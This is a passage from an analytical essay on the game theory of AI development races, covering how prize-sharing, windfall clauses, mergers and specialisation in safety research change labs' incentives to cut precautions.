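Enmity in this model is largely the lack of a stake in a rival's success. Suppose the loser would normally get nothing, but the developers agree that the winner will give it a share k of the prize. The winner keeps 1 − k, so the loser gets k/(1 − k) for every unit the winner keeps. Enmity falls from 1 to

(1 − 2k)/(1 − k)

A small stake improves safety very little. If the leader is ahead by 0.1 and there is no stake, its AI has a 10% chance of being safe. A stake of 10% raises this to 11%, and a stake of 25% raises it to 15%. At 45% the chance is 55%, and at 50% the developers no longer have any reason to cut precautions to win.

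A cash sale gives the follower no such interest in the system's success, but it can still remove a competitor. Whether this makes the race safer depends on which teams merge. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5 and an enmity of 1. Competition limits the leader to a safety level of 10%. If the leader absorbs the second team, its nearest rival is 0.5 behind, and it can raise its safety level to 50% even if it gains no capability from the purchase. But if the second team absorbs the third and reaches 1.0, the gap disappears and competition leaves neither team room for any precautions.

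These calculations apply the 2013 model to absorption, which Armstrong and colleagues did not model. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, extend it to a different way of sharing the prize. Under a windfall clause, firms pledge in advance to give a fraction τ of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. In their version, the pledge binds only if every competitor signs. They measure how much the firms dislike giving the money away by a "donation enmity" d, which is 0 if a donation is as good as keeping the money and 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. The clause multiplies the firms' enmity towards each other by

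(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

With two firms, an enmity of 0.5 and µ equal to 2, the chance of disaster without a clause is 23% if the firms know each other's capabilities. If they pledge the whole prize before they learn who is ahead, neither gains anything by winning, so both take full precautions. Both also expect to be better off than without the clause if d is at most about 0.4.

A leader can even benefit from signing after it knows it is ahead. Suppose the race limits it to a safety level of 50%, and d is 0.2. If it pledges 56% of the prize, it can reach full safety. It keeps 44% of the prize and values the donations at four-fifths of their amount, so its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.89.

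A windfall clause could therefore make a race less dangerous between companies that competition law prevents from merging. It would give a follower less reason to work on B than shares in the leader would, because the money goes to somebody else. Bova and colleagues note the concern that a firm with windfall profits may become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings, which would make the clause hard to enforce. The same problem applies to a follower's shares.

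### Whether danger makes developers stop

The more recent models deal with how fast or how carefully to build AI, not which technology to research, so any conclusions drawn from them about specialisation and absorption are inferences.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The more advanced technology determines the risk of a disaster, which would end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and each keeps earning from what it has built. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, they always stop between two limits. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. The upper limit is the first point at which a firm would stop even if it could count on its rival not to advance any further.

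In one of the paper's examples, each firm's revenue grows with its own technology, and the more advanced firm gets a larger share of the market. With one set of numbers, there is an equilibrium in which both firms stop at a technology level of about 3.5, by which point the chance of a disaster is 78%. If the firms split the market equally regardless of who was ahead, they would stop at about 1.0, with a 22% chance of disaster.

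Firms that had agreed to merge on fixed terms might behave like the firms with equal shares. But if each expects the more advanced firm to absorb the other, getting ahead becomes more valuable and both have a reason to go further. Expecting a merger could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the terms are set before the race or by its result.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, there is also an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes if each takes long enough to learn that the other has stopped. This equilibrium disappears when firms learn sooner, although each may still wait for confirmation that the other has stopped. Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information can be dangerous is compatible with this, because it concerns knowledge of how capable a rival is rather than whether it has stopped. Developers planning a merger could let each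 other's inspectors check whether work has stopped without revealing every research result.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a bleaker account. In the payoff formula given earlier, the first developer to deploy AGI bears an expected loss of (1 − π)D from a catastrophe. The second developer bears it too, and its payoff is

SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss therefore cancels out when a developer compares deploying first with letting its rival do so.

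Suppose the investment I is 20, the loss D is 100, the chance of success π is 50% and the second developer's share S is zero. Each developer prefers to deploy first once the system's value V is above 40, even though deployment has a negative expected payoff until V reaches 140. The paper calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Doubling D to 200 raises the upper end to 240 but leaves the lower end at 40, so a worse disaster enlarges the region without making the developers wait.

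If D is 100, someone who counted both developers' losses would wait until V reached 240. The developers would also wait that long if the second developer were guaranteed about 42% of the value. The required share rises with D but stays below half. This again favours absorption for a large shareholding over absorption for cash, although the model doesn't include takeovers and the second developer's share doesn't depend on what it has invented.

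The two models differ on whether danger deters developers. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a higher risk of disaster lowers both limits, so the firms stop sooner. The difference comes from how a rival responds when one developer holds back. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the rival deploys anyway, with the same chance of failure, so holding back prevents nothing. In *Racing to Ruin*, the rival may stop too. Absorption makes a two-developer race more like the one in *Racing to Ruin*, because an absorber with no other rival can prevent the disaster by waiting. An expected absorption doesn't have this effect until the developers have combined or agreed to stop together.

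### Whether fewer developers would be slower

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In this model, splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives. The paper also finds that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments.

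Their model also shows why the resources saved by avoiding duplication might not make AI safer. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Whether it also makes AGI safer depends on whether the market exceeds a critical size, above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Research capacity freed by specialisation might have a similar effect, since each firm could spend it on either speed or safety.

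Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, numerically models a related race, from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable, while a fixed 5% goes to safety research. Moving quickly improves a lab's chance of winning the market, but a catastrophe harms every lab.

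| Labs | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common limit on research | 69 months | 6% |

Removing one lab from a three-way race delays arrival by almost ten months and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points. In this calculation, each remaining lab keeps the same computers, but a lab that absorbed another would probably also get that lab's computers and could use them to go faster.

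The figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the common limit lowers it by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case. The ideal limit in the main case is extreme, since it leaves only 0.06% of computing power for capability research.

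Earlier sections counted each month saved as a gain. In Gan's three-lab race, however, a month's delay reduces the prize by only 0.25% and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. The labs would therefore be collectively better off if specialisation saved them no time during the dangerous period. Time saved earlier, before AI can automate its own development, need not shorten that period. The effect on safety depends greatly on whether A and B start the dangerous period or end it.

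Sharing results can even slow a race. If all the labs in the model published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full risk that its own research added. They would slow to the pace set by the common limit. Expecting to be absorbed at some later date has a much weaker effect, because each lab can keep its lead until the deal and may use it to get better terms.

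### Safety research as a speciality

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing would divert time and resources from safety research and make it harder for rivals to cooperate on it. Developers that expect to combine could instead divide safety research between them, as they would other subjects.

Suppose that making the complete system safe requires a method, C, which takes 30 units of research, exactly the capacity the leader freed by waiting for B. If the leader spends months 10 to 15 on C and B then arrives, it has a safe system at month 15. If the deal fails, it starts B at month 15 and has a safe system at month 25. It would also have finished A, B and C at month 25 on its own, so relying on the deal has not delayed it. Waiting delays the leader by five months only if it would otherwise have skipped C.

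The follower could also do C itself, which takes seven and a half months and leaves two and a half months for B before the leader absorbs the follower at month 10. The combined developer then has A and C and needs five more months for B, so it has a safe system at month 15. If the follower had spent all ten months on B, the combined developer would also need until month 15 to finish both B and C. But it could have an unsafe system at month 12 by leaving out C, and a leader under pressure from another rival might do that. Doing C first delays the earliest possible system by three months but ensures that the method exists.

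A follower that thinks its own methods are safer might try to win the race instead of specialising. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls the extra value such a developer sees in winning a "saviour premium", equal to D multiplied by the difference between the two developers' chances of success. With I at 20 and D at 100, a developer that gives itself a 50% chance and its rival 40% will deploy once V is above 20, compared with 40 without the premium. If the leader adopted the safer method, the difference in their chances would disappear, so selling C to the leader could reduce the danger more than trying to beat it.

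However, each developer may leave C to the other. Suppose C raises the chance of a safe system from 50% to 80%, a safe system is worth 100, and the developers will share this value equally after they combine. C is then worth 15 to each of them. If doing C costs 12, each would do it if it knew the other wouldn't, but would much rather the other did it. If they can't agree, in one equilibrium each does C with a probability of 20%, so 64% of the time nobody does it. Dividing A and B was easier because both developers had to do some research anyway and neither minded much which technology it got.

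A larger disaster makes it less likely that nobody does C. If a failure would also lower each developer's payoff by 150, C is worth 60 to each, and in the same kind of equilibrium each does it with a probability of 80%. The chance that nobody does it falls to 4%. The size of the disaster cancelled out of the decision to deploy, but it matters here because doing C changes the probability of the disaster. If a disaster harmed only the developer that caused it, as in the race model in *To regulate or not* (2019), the leader would have a stronger reason to do C itself or pay for it.

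Whether the follower specialises in safety depends first on whether it gains enough from C. With a 30% stake and no other loss from a disaster, it gains 9 from C, which costs 12, so it won't do the work unaided. The leader gains 21, so it could pay the follower 5 to do C, and both would be better off than if C weren't done. As with B, they need to agree on the price before the work starts.

The leader also has to be willing to use C, and it needs some safety researchers of its own to recognise a good method. It might not use a method that makes the system much slower or more expensive, especially if a third developer is close behind. A follower's method is more likely to be used if it has little effect on the system's speed or expense.

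Even a method that takes few resources to use can lose some of its benefit if labs respond by racing faster. Gan considers a case where every month of safety research produces 25% more useful knowledge. If the three labs kept to the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. Making C available to the leader would probably help less than the follower hoped, unless their agreement also limited how fast the leader could go.

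The worst outcome is that the leader leaves C to the follower and the deal then fails. The leader would have an unsafe system at month 20, and the follower would have a safety method but no system to use it on. The follower could prevent this by publishing C, but it would then have nothing to sell. If it needs the money, it can ask the leader to pay a fee for C even if the rest of the sale falls through.
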